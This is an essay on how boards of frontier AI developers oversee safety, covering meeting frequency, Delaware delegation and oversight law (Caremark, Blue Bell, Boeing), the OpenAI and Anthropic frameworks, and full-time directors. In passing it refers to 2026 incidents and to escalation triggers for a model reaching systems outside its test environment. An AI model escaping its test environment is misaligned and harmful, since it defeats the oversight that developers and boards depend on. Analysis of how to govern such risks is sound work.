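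Rare accidents are also difficult to study statistically. Vafeas's data covered at most 1,535 company-years (307 companies for five years). If a type of disaster happened once in every 500 company-years, his sample would contain about three. Five frontier AI developers would need a century to produce 500 company-years. To find out whether frequent meetings make AI developers safer, researchers will need measures that change more often, such as how long an incident takes to reach the board and how often directors learn of one from the press.

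### The costs of meeting more often

Frequent meetings take up executives' time. Suppose each meeting occupies eight executives for three hours and their staff spend another 80 hours preparing for it, for a total of 104 hours. A board that meets quarterly would then require 416 hours of work a year. A weekly board would require 5,408, roughly the work of three full-time employees. A company with thousands of employees can easily spare that many hours, but the work would fall largely on the people who run testing and security, whose time is scarce, especially during an incident.

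A weekly meeting could be simpler than a quarterly one, though. Three directors on a safety committee could hold a one-hour call with the head of security and read the incident log that engineers already keep, without anyone preparing slides. The main demand might then be on the directors' time. A two-hour meeting every week would use 104 of the 260 hours a year that OpenAI reported for its directors in 2024, not counting time spent reading.

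Jensen's complaint about agendas is harder to answer. For *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2013), Miriam Schwartz-Ziv and Michael Weisbach read the minutes of board and committee meetings at eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. Directors were given only one option in 99% of the matters they discussed, and they disagreed with the chief executive 2.5% of the time. They asked for more information or a later update on 8% of matters. Directors may have agreed in some cases because the proposals were good, or because executives had already dropped the bad ones.

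When management sets a board's agenda, the usual remedy is to give an outside director some control over it. Microsoft's lead independent director has the final say on the agenda and schedule of board meetings. Meta's can add agenda items without the chairman's agreement, given advance notice. To oversee AI safety, a board could also require certain items at every meeting, such as a list of every test that staff stopped or restarted since the last one. Executives who wanted to hide something would then have to leave it off a list the board regularly receives, which is riskier than never mentioning it. These measures still depend on directors knowing which items to ask for.

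Directors who meet weekly may also start to manage the company. Executives may put off decisions until the next meeting, partly to share the blame if things go wrong. Directors who have helped choose the settings for a test lose some of the detachment that makes outside directors useful, because they are in a poor position to criticise those settings after an accident.

A committee can, however, meet weekly to hear reports without making decisions, and its minutes can record that it received a report and approved nothing. This won't always work, because an engineer who describes a plan and hears no objection may reasonably conclude that the directors are happy with it. The chair would have to keep repeating that silence is not approval, and executives would have to believe it.

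Weekly meetings can also become dull. If little happens at 45 out of 50, directors may stop preparing and miss a warning at one of the other five. A board could vary its schedule with the risk, meeting weekly while a powerful model is in training or undergoing dangerous tests, and monthly or quarterly at other times. The schedule would have to follow training and testing rather than release dates, because the OpenAI incidents of 2026 arose while models were still inside the company. If a developer nearly always has a large model in training, its board would meet weekly for most of the year.

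## Which decisions a board can delegate to executives

Executives and engineers make nearly all of a company's decisions, however often the board meets. Company law permits this and gives little guidance on which decisions the directors should keep. A board that delegates the wrong ones can lose control of safety while keeping all its legal powers.

### What Delaware law allows

Section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* allows a board to manage a company itself or direct others who manage it. Section 142 allows the board or the bylaws to set each officer's duties, so a board can set written limits on what the chief executive may approve alone.

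Section 141(c) lets a board assign work to a committee of one or more directors, which can exercise almost all the board's powers. For companies formed since July 1996, the main exceptions are changing the bylaws and approving matters that the law also requires shareholders to approve, such as most mergers. If the board had given it the power, a two-person safety committee could therefore halt a model with the board's full authority.

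Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees or outside experts. The directors must reasonably believe the subject is within the person's competence, and the company must have chosen the person with reasonable care. A director with no technical training can therefore accept a test report from the head of security without repeating the tests. A director who ignored a warning that the report was wrong would find it harder to claim good faith.

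These rules apply to OpenAI and Anthropic, although a nonprofit such as the OpenAI Foundation can set up its management differently in its charter. Texas law governs SpaceX.

Delaware also gives directors a lot of freedom in business decisions they make loyally and carefully, a policy the state's guide calls *The Delaware Way*. A board that studied the question and then let executives approve every model release would probably be acting lawfully. Directors who delegate face more legal risk if they stop paying attention afterwards.

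### The duty of oversight

William Allen (1996), in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, moved away from the 1963 ruling that did not require directors to look for wrongdoing. Allen was the chief judge of the Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's company cases. Shareholders of Caremark, a healthcare company, had sued its directors for failing to prevent employees' alleged violations of federal and state laws. Allen approved a modest settlement because he thought the claim was weak, but he wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for reporting such problems to them.

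Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this duty in 2006, in *Stone v. Ritter*. Directors can breach it by failing completely to set up a reporting system, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring it. Either way, carelessness isn't enough, and the shareholders have to show bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were not doing their job. Allen had called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff, and for years courts dismissed most such claims early.

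One lawsuit that survived concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. The company had received five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. According to the complaint, none of these results reached the board. The only mention of food safety in the board's 2014 minutes was an executive's remark that an outside sanitation audit had gone well.

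A lower court dismissed the case because it thought the shareholders' real complaint was that Blue Bell's controls had worked badly. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Chief Justice Leo Strine (2019) reversed that decision. Blue Bell's managers had to follow detailed food safety rules, but its board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Food safety was central to the company's survival because it sold only ice cream, and the judges could infer that the directors had made no effort to oversee it. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) predicted that shareholders' lawyers would use the ruling after other serious safety failures.

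### What Boeing's board did not hear

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing everyone on board. Shareholders sued the directors, and Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let their main claim proceed in *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). The facts in her opinion come from the shareholders' complaint and company documents, and were never tested at trial.

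In August 2011 Boeing's board approved the 737 MAX, a redesign of an older plane with larger engines. Three people at the meeting said that no director asked how the engines would affect safety. The board then gave the chief executive full authority to settle the final specifications and to build and deliver the plane without returning to the board for approval.

The larger engines made the plane tend to pitch upwards, so engineers added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down. In 2016 they changed it so that a reading from a single, unreliable sensor could set it off. An internal analysis found that the result could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, but Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four. Boeing's lawyer told the court that nothing in the record suggested anyone had briefed the board on MCAS before the first crash.

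None of the board's five committees was responsible for the safety of the planes. The audit committee handled risk in general but concentrated on money and production. Engineers could take safety concerns to an internal Safety Review Board, which had no link to the directors. The chief executive sent the directors a monthly business summary that did not cover product safety.

After the first 737 MAX crash, which killed 189 people, Boeing's chief executive waited a week before writing to the directors, and told them the plane was safe. The board held an optional phone call on 23 November. At its formal meeting in December, it set aside five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash, among other things. In February 2019 the board decided to put off its own investigation, and a second 737 MAX crashed the following month. The directors first heard from the heads of engineering and safety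 at the airliner division in April.

The directors argued that they had followed the plane's certification by the US aviation regulator and had visited the factories. Zurn replied that meeting a regulator's requirements was different from having a way for the board to learn about safety. The directors settled later in 2021 for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

In *Boeing*, Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021) place the Boeing case in a series of rulings that exposed independent directors to possible personal liability after product-safety failures. The legal requirement is still modest. A board that made a committee responsible for the company's main danger, discussed that danger on a schedule and required regular reports would have a strong defence, even if the reports were poor. Boeing's decision to delegate the design of the plane was not itself the legal problem.

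It is also uncertain how far these rulings apply to AI, because food and aircraft makers operate under detailed safety regulations and frontier AI developers mostly do not. That is beginning to change with California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for violating them, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). No Delaware court appears to have ruled on a board's oversight of AI safety. Lawsuits over board oversight also depend on harm to the company, so they would be a poor response to an accident that mainly hurt other people.

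### Formal and real authority

Boeing's directors could have called the 737 MAX back for review at any time, but didn't know they had a reason to. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole analysed this kind of situation in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), where they distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over the decision. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information. A superior who knows little about the options will usually approve what a better-informed subordinate proposes, as long as their interests are reasonably close.

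A simplified version of their model shows when this matters. Let *E* be the probability that the board learns enough to pick the best option itself. Otherwise it accepts the executives' proposal, which is also the best option with probability *a*. If a good decision is worth *B* and a bad one nothing, then:

expected value = *B* × [*E* + (1 − *E*) × *a*]

If executives would make the right choice 95% of the time, raising the board's knowledge (*E*) from 20% to 80% raises the chance of a good decision from 96% to 99%. If they would make the right choice only half the time, the same increase raises that chance from 60% to 90%. Directors with limited hours should therefore spend them on decisions where the stakes are high and the executives' interests differ most from the board's.

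The model was not designed for safety oversight, and it leaves some things out. In particular, a board can refuse a release it doesn't understand. But refusing costs the company money, and directors who can't explain their refusal will come under pressure to give in. If they approve every release because they lack grounds to object, the executives have real authority over releases even though the board has a veto.

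Aghion and Tirole also found that subordinates who expect their superiors to overrule them put less effort into finding good options. An engineer might spend less time designing a safer test if they expected the directors to redesign it. A board therefore has a reason to leave some decisions to executives even when it has time to make them.

### Four tests for a decision

Before delegating a decision, a board can ask how severe the harm from it could be, whether the company could reverse it, how often it comes up, and whether the executives would benefit from a particular choice. Severity corresponds to *B* in the formula, and a conflict of interest lowers *a*. If a decision comes up every day, the board would need too many hours to learn enough about each case. If the company can easily reverse a decision, the board can check it later.

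The table applies these questions to six decisions. The answers are judgements, and the frequencies are rough.

| Decision | Worst plausible harm | Reversible? | How often | Do executives gain from one answer? | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine update to a released model | Moderate | Yes, by restoring the old version | Weekly | A little | Executives |
| Wider tool access for a model in testing | Severe, if it attacks outside systems | Not after it has acted | Daily | Somewhat, as tests go faster | Engineers, within limits set by the board |
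| Finding that a model is below a dangerous-capability threshold | Severe | Partly | Several times a year | Yes, it avoids costly safeguards | Executives, but the board sees the evidence first |
| Release of a major model | Severe | Partly, but not if the company publishes the model itself | Several times a year | Yes, it brings in revenue | Board |
| Restart after a serious incident | Severe | Not if the incident happens again | Once or twice a year | Yes, delays are expensive | Board |
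| Loosening the safety framework | Severe, as it affects later decisions | Yes, but later decisions may not be | Once or twice a year | Yes, it removes constraints | Board |

Decisions about tool access are the hardest to assign, because tool access is dangerous and the decisions come up too often for the board to approve each one. The board can instead approve a general limit, such as a ban on giving internet access to a model in a hacking test unless automatic monitoring is running. Engineers can then decide individual cases within that limit and escalate only exceptions.

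Deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold takes more than technical expertise, because test results are often ambiguous and a finding that the model is below the threshold can save the company months of work on safeguards. The finding also affects the release decision. Directors who are told only that a model is below the threshold will find it hard to argue for stronger protections, so they should see the test results while these are still open to dispute.

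A board that reserves decisions about restarting after serious incidents must define "serious". If executives classify the incidents, they can avoid the board by calling one minor. OpenAI's staff may well have considered the July 2026 server crash an ordinary fault when they resumed testing. The definition should depend on easily checked facts, such as whether a model reached a system outside its test environment.

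### Who decides at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 safety frameworks both set out a sequence of decisions that began with executives. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so its current procedure may differ.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and a description of the safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can ask for information and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Changes to the framework go through the same process.

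Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff wrote a report on a model's capabilities and, where necessary, another on its safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether the model could go ahead. Before deploying it, they had to send their decision and the evidence to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board had to approve any change to the policy, after consultation with the Trust.

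Anthropic's board therefore had the stronger position on changes to the rules, and was supposed to see the evidence before deployment. Neither board had to approve releases. To stop one, the directors would have had to act on their own initiative, perhaps within days, against executives who had already decided to go ahead. Both companies' decision processes also dealt mainly with capability thresholds and deployment, and less with the everyday choices about testing that caused OpenAI's problems in 2026.

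Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was also less independent than the title might suggest. Jared Kaplan, who took over the role in 2024, is a co-founder. Founders may care a great deal about safety, but they have a large financial interest in the company's success and work closely with the chief executive.

Other developers were often vaguer. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and found that the frameworks often left unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. Many frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. On risk governance, the median score was 20%, although a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have reached 75%. The scores measure what companies put in writing, and a company might do better or worse in practice. But a director needs a written rule to judge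 whether an executive has exceeded his authority.

### Keeping delegated decisions within limits

A written limit should specify what executives may do without asking the board, and for how long. Boeing's board approved the 737 MAX once, without conditions, so executives did not need its approval for a major change to the flight software five years later. An AI developer's board could make each approval expire after a year, or whenever the model gains access to new tools. Otherwise, a series of small changes, each within the executives' authority, could add up to something the board would not have approved.

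Escalation triggers deal with events that the limits did not anticipate, or that someone has allowed to happen anyway. They work best if staff don't have to judge how serious an event is, since people often underestimate a problem before they understand it. A developer might use triggers like these:

| Event | Who reports it to the board | What happens until the board decides |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a system outside its test environment | Head of security | The test stops |
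| Staff test dangerous capabilities with monitoring switched off | Head of monitoring | Similar tests stop |
| Two teams disagree on whether a model has crossed a threshold | Head of evaluations | The release waits |
| A model reaches outside users without the required review | Secretary of the review group | Those users lose access |

If Blue Bell had required staff to report any repeated positive test for listeria to the directors, the directors would have been alerted in January 2014, more than a year before the recall. But reporting rules can be too sensitive. If directors get an alert every day, they will start to skim the alerts, and staff may look for ways to avoid reporting.

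Under the rule in the last column of the table, executives stop until the board approves continuing. Under the opposite rule, they notify the board and continue unless it objects, so a board that is slow or hard to reach has in effect agreed. Stopping by default means that a slow board delays the company's work, which gives executives a reason to explain the problem quickly but also a reason not to report it. This default works best for tests and releases, which can wait a few days. Staff must still be free to fix a dangerous fault without waiting for permission.

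Directors can also check a random sample of delegated decisions afterwards. Suppose engineers make 400 decisions about test settings in a quarter and a director reviews 30. If 10% of the decisions broke the rules, the sample has a 96% chance of including at least one violation. The chance falls to about 45% if 2% broke the rules, and to 7.5% if only one decision did. Sampling can reveal frequent violations, but it will usually miss a single dangerous exception. At 15 minutes each, the reviews would take 30 hours a year, or 12% of the 260 hours that OpenAI reported for its directors in 2024. The director or an outside auditor should draw the sample from automatic logs, because executives could leave out awkward cases.

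All these safeguards depend on somebody telling the board the truth. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that executives, like directors, have a duty of oversight, which includes reporting warning signs upwards. *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, argues that AI companies need a safety reporting system based on this ruling. Despite these legal duties, a chief executive who controls all reporting to the board can still decide what it learns.

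Banks deal with this partly by having the heads of risk and internal audit report directly to directors. Such reporting was rare in the twelve AI frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic's described in detail a role close to that of a chief risk officer. Direct reporting helps most if the chief executive can't dismiss or demote the person reporting, and some proposals would extend this protection to whole safety teams.

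### OpenAI's board before November 2023

From 2019, when OpenAI created a for-profit arm, until November 2023, the nonprofit's directors had formal authority over the whole organisation and could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Some of them later said they did not get the information they needed to use that authority well.

Much of the evidence comes from people who were in conflict with Altman. Tasha McCauley, a director from 2018 to 2023, gave a recorded deposition in the lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI developer. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported her testimony that the nonprofit structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed. She said that Altman lied and resisted oversight, and that the board doubted whether it could trust what he told it. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) also reported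 that former directors criticised Altman's honesty, and described complaints about Musk's temper and technical competence.

Helen Toner, who voted with McCauley to dismiss Altman, had made similar claims on *The TED AI Show* podcast in 2024. She said the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, replied in *The Economist* that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, and that the underlying model had already been available for over eight months. This is a fair point about how dangerous the launch seemed at the time, but the launch transformed the company, so a board would normally expect to hear of it in advance.

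There were also disputes about whether OpenAI had followed its own review process. OpenAI and its investor Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, a group of staff who reviewed models before release. The journalist Keach Hagey reports in *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (2025) that Altman told the directors in late 2022 that this group had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the group had approved only one.

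Hagey also reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before getting the group's approval. The independent directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned the test. Microsoft at first denied testing without approval, but later confirmed it to the *New York Times* and said the group had approved the tests afterwards.

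Musk's lawyer also alleged at the trial that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. He asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert on nonprofits for Musk's side, to assume this was true. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Because his answer rested on that assumption, it doesn't establish that the conduct happened. OpenAI's lawyer stressed that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology, and Schizer replied that he didn't need to in order to judge what a board should do.

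OpenAI's main answer to the former directors is a review it commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale. In March 2024 the company said the firm had concluded that Altman's dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety, and that his conduct had not required his removal. The firm had interviewed the former directors and examined more than 30,000 documents. But OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers dealt with particular incidents.

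If Hagey's account is right, Toner's request for documents worked as a spot check and took her little time. The board learned of the test in India only because an employee chose to speak up. A rule that the Deployment Safety Board must report every unapproved test directly to the directors would have been more reliable. That rule would still have needed staff who knew about the tests and were free to speak, and OpenAI later lost some of the people who might have reported them. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, testified that in late 2024 the company dissolved her team, which had studied the risks of advanced AI. She also feared that the new directors had less safety experience than the ones they replaced.

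By November 2023 the directors who voted to dismiss Altman no longer trusted his reports and had few other sources of information. Before dismissing him, they could have demanded documents, hired an outside investigator or required their own approval for each release. Any of those steps would have taken more of their time and might have alerted him that his job was at risk.

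## The case for and against a full-time board

OpenAI's directors might have found better sources of information before November 2023 if overseeing the company had been their main job. However, nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal for full-time directors at a frontier AI developer. Not For Private Gain complained that the SSC's members all work part-time, and a few people in online discussions have said that the trustees who can elect most of Anthropic's directors should do that job full-time. Neither complaint came with a design for a full-time board. Pieced together from such complaints and from older writing about company boards, the argument runs roughly as follows:

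1. Safety decisions at a frontier AI developer are frequent and technical.
2. Judging them takes more time than part-time directors have.
3. Directors who rely on executives' summaries cannot properly oversee those executives.
4. So some of the directors should do the work full-time.

### Which decisions are frequent

A sceptic can object that engineers should make the daily decisions about test settings, and that the decisions a board can sensibly reserve for itself come up perhaps once or twice a month.

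The best reply is that directors need to follow many small decisions even though they shouldn't make them. Spotting a pattern like the one at OpenAI in May and June 2026 takes regular attention to material that looks dull most days. A director who checks in once a month will mostly see what others have already judged important.

The pace could also increase a great deal. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, noted OpenAI's prediction that AI might be able to do all AI research within 18 months. His own estimate ranged from several months to several years. He thought algorithms could improve more in the six months after that point than they have in the nearly ten years since researchers invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. That would be almost twenty times the past rate. If safety decisions sped up as much, a decision that now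 comes up once a year would come up about every three weeks.

Part-time directors would struggle at that speed, but full-time directors probably would too. The board's most useful power might then be to slow the work down until people could follow it. Directors can insist on that without working full-time, as long as they recognise when it is necessary.

### How much time is enough

Earlier estimates suggested that a director might need 15 hours to study the evidence for one release. Suppose that each of the board's other reserved decisions takes as long, and that in a year the board decides on six releases, six findings about capability thresholds, two restarts and two changes to the safety framework. Those 16 decisions would take 240 of the 260 hours that OpenAI reported, leaving 20 for everything else. The estimate is too high in one respect, because a threshold finding and the release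 that depends on it share much of their evidence. But it includes no time for reading incident reports or talking to engineers.

So 260 hours a year is probably too little, but that doesn't mean a director needs 1,800. With 500 hours a year, or less than a day and a half a week, a director could study all 16 decisions in half the time and spend the rest on other work. The remaining 1,300 hours are worthwhile only if directors learn something important by following the company from day to day.

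There is some anecdotal evidence that directors understand a company better when they spend more time there. In Brookings' *The Case for Professional Corporate Boards*, Robert Pozen, a former chairman of the fund manager MFS, describes a long-serving director of a technology company who had to step in as its chief executive. After three months the man told Pozen that he had thought he knew a lot about the company, "but boy was I wrong". Pozen also describes the head of a Canadian company's audit committee, who began visiting its offices a few days a month and soon knew its financial problems well. The first example favours full-time work, but the Canadian director seems to have learned what he needed in far less time.

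An AI developer's safety problems may be harder to understand from occasional visits than a company's accounts, which follow standard rules that an experienced accountant already knows. A new director would have to learn how the developer trains, tests and monitors its models, and much of that will have changed a year later. This is a decent argument for full-time work in the first few months, but a weaker one after that.

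### Who writes the summaries

A full-time director would also rely on summaries, because a developer produces far more test results, monitoring alerts and internal messages than anyone could read. A sceptic of full-time boards can therefore argue that the problem is who writes the summaries, and that a part-time director with an independent source of information is better informed than a full-time director without one.

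Full-time directors have a better chance of finding independent sources. They can sit in on an incident review, ask to see the data behind a chart, and get to know engineers well enough to hear about a worry before anyone puts it in writing. But all of this requires engineers who are willing to talk, and executives decide whether those engineers keep their jobs.

OpenAI dismissed three safety employees around the start of October 2026. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the SSC and two other oversight groups that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. According to their letter, Balesni had been working on commitments between AI companies, in discussion with board members and senior executives. OpenAI says that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information and denies punishing them for being outspoken, according to KJZZ's *Fired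 OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right, but staff who believe the letter are likely to be more careful about what they say to directors, whether those directors work full-time or part-time.

Well-informed directors may also yield to commercial pressure. In *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, Toner and McCauley (2024) concluded from their own service that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". If so, a full-time board might understand the danger of a release better and approve it anyway. Toner and McCauley were arguing for regulation, and well-informed directors would still be preferable until it arrives. But adding hours could achieve little unless directors are secure enough to oppose the company.

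### Dependence on the company

A part-time director with another career can resign on principle without losing much income. OpenAI's highest-paid outside director received about $144,000 in 2024, a small sum for someone running another company. A full-time director who gave up another job for a seat paying, say, $500,000 a year would lose their livelihood if they lost the seat. That director has a reason to stay on good terms with whoever decides on reappointment.

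Gilson and Gordon acknowledge that boards expecting much more time from directors will have to pay them much more, and that people have seen high pay as a threat to independence because management has traditionally influenced the choice of directors. *CEO Compensation, Director Compensation, and Firm Performance* (2006), by Ivan Brick, Oded Palmon and John Wald, provides some evidence for this worry. They found that companies that paid their directors unusually well also tended to pay their chief executives unusually well, and that both kinds of excess pay were associated with poor performance. They thought a likely explanation was that directors and chief executives were doing each other favors. The directors in their data were part-time, and a full-time director would have several times as much pay at stake.

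Directors can also come to identify with a company for reasons other than money. They share its offices, like its staff and start to think its critics don't understand how hard the work is. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear power plants and reassigns them after at most seven years, partly to prevent this.

Japan comes closest to a real test of full-time overseers inside companies. Under its Companies Act, a large listed company can choose a structure with at least three corporate auditors, who monitor the directors. At least half must come from outside the company, and at least one must work full-time. They serve four-year terms, and shareholders need a two-thirds majority to dismiss them. The auditors can investigate the company and ask a court to stop illegal acts, but they have no vote on the board and can't dismiss the chief executive.

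In Japan, a company's full-time auditor is often a former employee. Olympus, a camera and medical equipment maker, hid more than $1 billion in losses. Its full-time auditor, Hideo Yamada, had worked in its finance department, and in 2012 he pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud. His full-time hours and legal protection didn't help, because he was involved in what he was supposed to uncover. The case suggests that full-time overseers should come from outside the company, though one case doesn't discredit the whole Japanese system.

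The usual reply to worries about dependence is a long, fixed, nonrenewable term, which leaves the director no reappointment to hope for. Delaware law makes long terms difficult for most companies because a board can divide its directors into at most three classes, which limits each term to three years. Shareholders can remove directors on such a board only for cause, unless the charter states otherwise. But a charter can let holders of a special class of shares elect directors for any term the charter specifies. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors through shares of this kind, so Anthropic could in principle amend its charter to create a safety director with a single six-year term.

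Longer terms give directors more time to grow attached to the company. In *Zombie Board* (2018), Sterling Huang and Gilles Hilary found that company value rose with the average tenure of outside directors up to a point, then fell. Britain's corporate governance code treats more than nine years on a board as likely to impair independence. A single term of about six years looks like a sensible compromise, though no study of safety supports that exact number. Six years is also a long time in AI. A director who began a six-year term in 2020, when GPT-3 came out and could barely hold a conversation, would have finished in 2026, the year of the attack on Hugging Face.

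A director on a fixed term who hopes for a senior job at an AI company afterwards may also try to avoid a reputation for blocking releases. The Federal Reserve Act deals with this kind of conflict by barring governors from working for a member bank for two years after they leave, unless they have served a full term. An AI developer could write a similar ban into a director's contract, but it would have to compensate the director, and the ban would put off some good candidates.

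Paying directors in company shares would make matters worse, since a director who halts a release may be reducing the value of their own holdings. In the Brookings article, Pozen wants professional directors to receive 75% of their pay in stock, up from an average of 58%, and Gilson and Gordon want long-term stock to make up most of it. Both of these company law proposals are meant to produce directors who will support profitable risks, so they suit AI safety poorly. Gilson and Gordon concede that directors with modest pay and a reputation to protect may have better incentives for compliance. Safety oversight is more like compliance than like business strategy. A fixed salary would therefore suit a safety director better, particularly if a trust or the shareholders set it in advance for the whole term.

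### Two managements

Pozen thought the most serious objection to his own model was that directors would get too involved in running the company. A full-time director works on site and has time to weigh in on decisions such as how to test a model. Engineers may start asking for the director's view before they act, and the head of security may end up with two bosses who have different priorities. If an accident follows, the executives and the director can each blame the other, because the director knew about the plan but the executives were in charge.

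Pozen's answer was to limit what directors do between meetings. Members of a pay committee, for example, could talk to managers and personnel staff about how the company's pay policies were working, but could not discuss any individual's pay. Under similar limits, a safety director could read any log, question any employee and watch any test, but could not give instructions. If the director wanted something changed, the board would have to vote on it and pass the decision to the chief executive.

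A director might still need the power to stop a test in an emergency. Stopping a test is easier to separate from managing than giving other orders is, because the director doesn't have to say what the engineers should do instead. The separation isn't complete, because a director who rejects several designs for a test does much to determine which design is finally used.

Private equity firms, which buy companies to resell them, are much less worried about this. According to Gilson and Gordon, the board of a company owned by such a firm often includes someone whose job is to follow the company's strategy in detail. This person talks to the chief executive frequently, deals directly with the executives below and sets the board's agenda. This may work because the private equity firm owns the company and is happy to share responsibility for running it. A safety director would have no such stake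 and would need to stay detached from management.

### Finding the people

Pozen observed that the people best qualified to oversee a company usually work for its competitors, so he expected most professional directors to be retired executives, who often stop work at around 60 in good health and want something to do. Retirees are a less promising source of directors for AI safety, because the field is young and most people with current technical knowledge are in mid-career. Many of them work for a frontier developer and own its shares. Others include academics, staff at nonprofit research groups and government scientists.

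OpenAI's two best-known technical directors come from that last group of occupations, and both kept their jobs. Kolter is a professor. Christiano remains a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The government therefore lost his help with evaluating any company's models, which shows that part-time service has drawbacks for the other employer too. It isn't known whether either man would have joined OpenAI's board if he had been required to give up his other work. Christiano also didn't say in his statement how many hours he will give to the board.

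Universities often let professors take leave for a year or two, but seldom for six, so the fixed terms that protect directors from pressure would make it harder to recruit academics. But only ten people would be needed to give each of the five developers two full-time directors. Their pay would be a minor expense for companies that spend billions on computing, even if it had to compete with senior researchers' salaries.

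### Professional directors in company law

Lawyers and investors have proposed "professional" directors for decades, but they have meant several different things by the term. In *Reinventing the Outside Director* (1991), Ronald Gilson and Reinier Kraakman argued that directors should be dependent on shareholders as well as independent of managers. Under their proposal, pension funds and other large investors would set up an organisation to recruit career directors, each serving on perhaps six companies' boards. The investors would monitor these directors and could drop those who performed badly.

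American investors never built this system. Italy has part of it. Its law reserves at least one seat on a listed company's board for a candidate of minority shareholders, and fund managers there put forward joint lists of candidates, but those directors are not necessarily full-time professionals. Making directors depend on investors would also be a doubtful benefit at an AI developer, because investors may gain from a release that puts other people at risk.

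For large, complex companies, Pozen wanted about six outside directors instead of ten or eleven, because members of large groups tend to leave the work to one another. Most would be experts in the company's main business. He pointed out that before the 2008 crisis, only one of Citigroup's independent directors had ever worked for a financial services firm. Each professional director would earn about $400,000, compared with the average of $213,000 at the time, but six would cost roughly as much as the larger board. Pozen expected companies to resist, and thought bank regulators or activist shareholders would have to push them. Regulators had already pressed Citigroup and other banks to replace generalists with retired bankers, but the full model has not become standard anywhere.

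Neither proposal would produce a board that works full time for one company. A professional director with six equal seats and a 225-day working year has about 300 hours for each company. Pozen asked for at least two days a month plus six full-day meetings, or 240 hours a year. He also wrote that his directors would work roughly twice the hours of an average director and treat the board as their "primary occupation", which would imply a good deal more than his minimum. OpenAI's reported 260 hours already fall between 240 and 300. Pozen's proposal would mainly give OpenAI a smaller board with more experts.

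Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson propose letting a company hire another firm, a "board service provider", to act as its board. In *Boards-R-Us*, Henderson (2013) compares today's directors to lawyers barred from forming law firms. Each director works alone and part-time, and has to get information and expertise from someone else, often the managers. A board service provider could employ full-time specialists and share them among its clients. It would also have a reputation to protect, and Henderson thinks judges might be more willing to hold a firm liable than an individual.

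No US corporation can currently appoint a firm as its board, because state law requires directors to be human beings, although partnerships can do something similar by having a company serve as general partner. A firm with machine-learning experts, security engineers and lawyers could probably judge a safety case better than eight busy individuals. However, wanting to keep the client's business might bias its judgment. Arthur Andersen, for example, had expertise and a famous name, but Enron paid it more for consulting than for auditing in 2000. The firm would also struggle to share its AI specialists among several developers, because US antitrust law generally forbids the same person to be a director of two competing corporations.

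Gilson and Gordon's Board 3.0 comes closest to what an AI developer would need. It keeps ordinary part-time directors and adds a few "empowered" ones, who would probably be in mid-career and would serve limited terms so that managers couldn't win them over. They would sit on a strategy review committee, supported by an in-house office of analysts, and could also hire outside consultants. Gilson and Gordon don't specify how many hours the directors would work.

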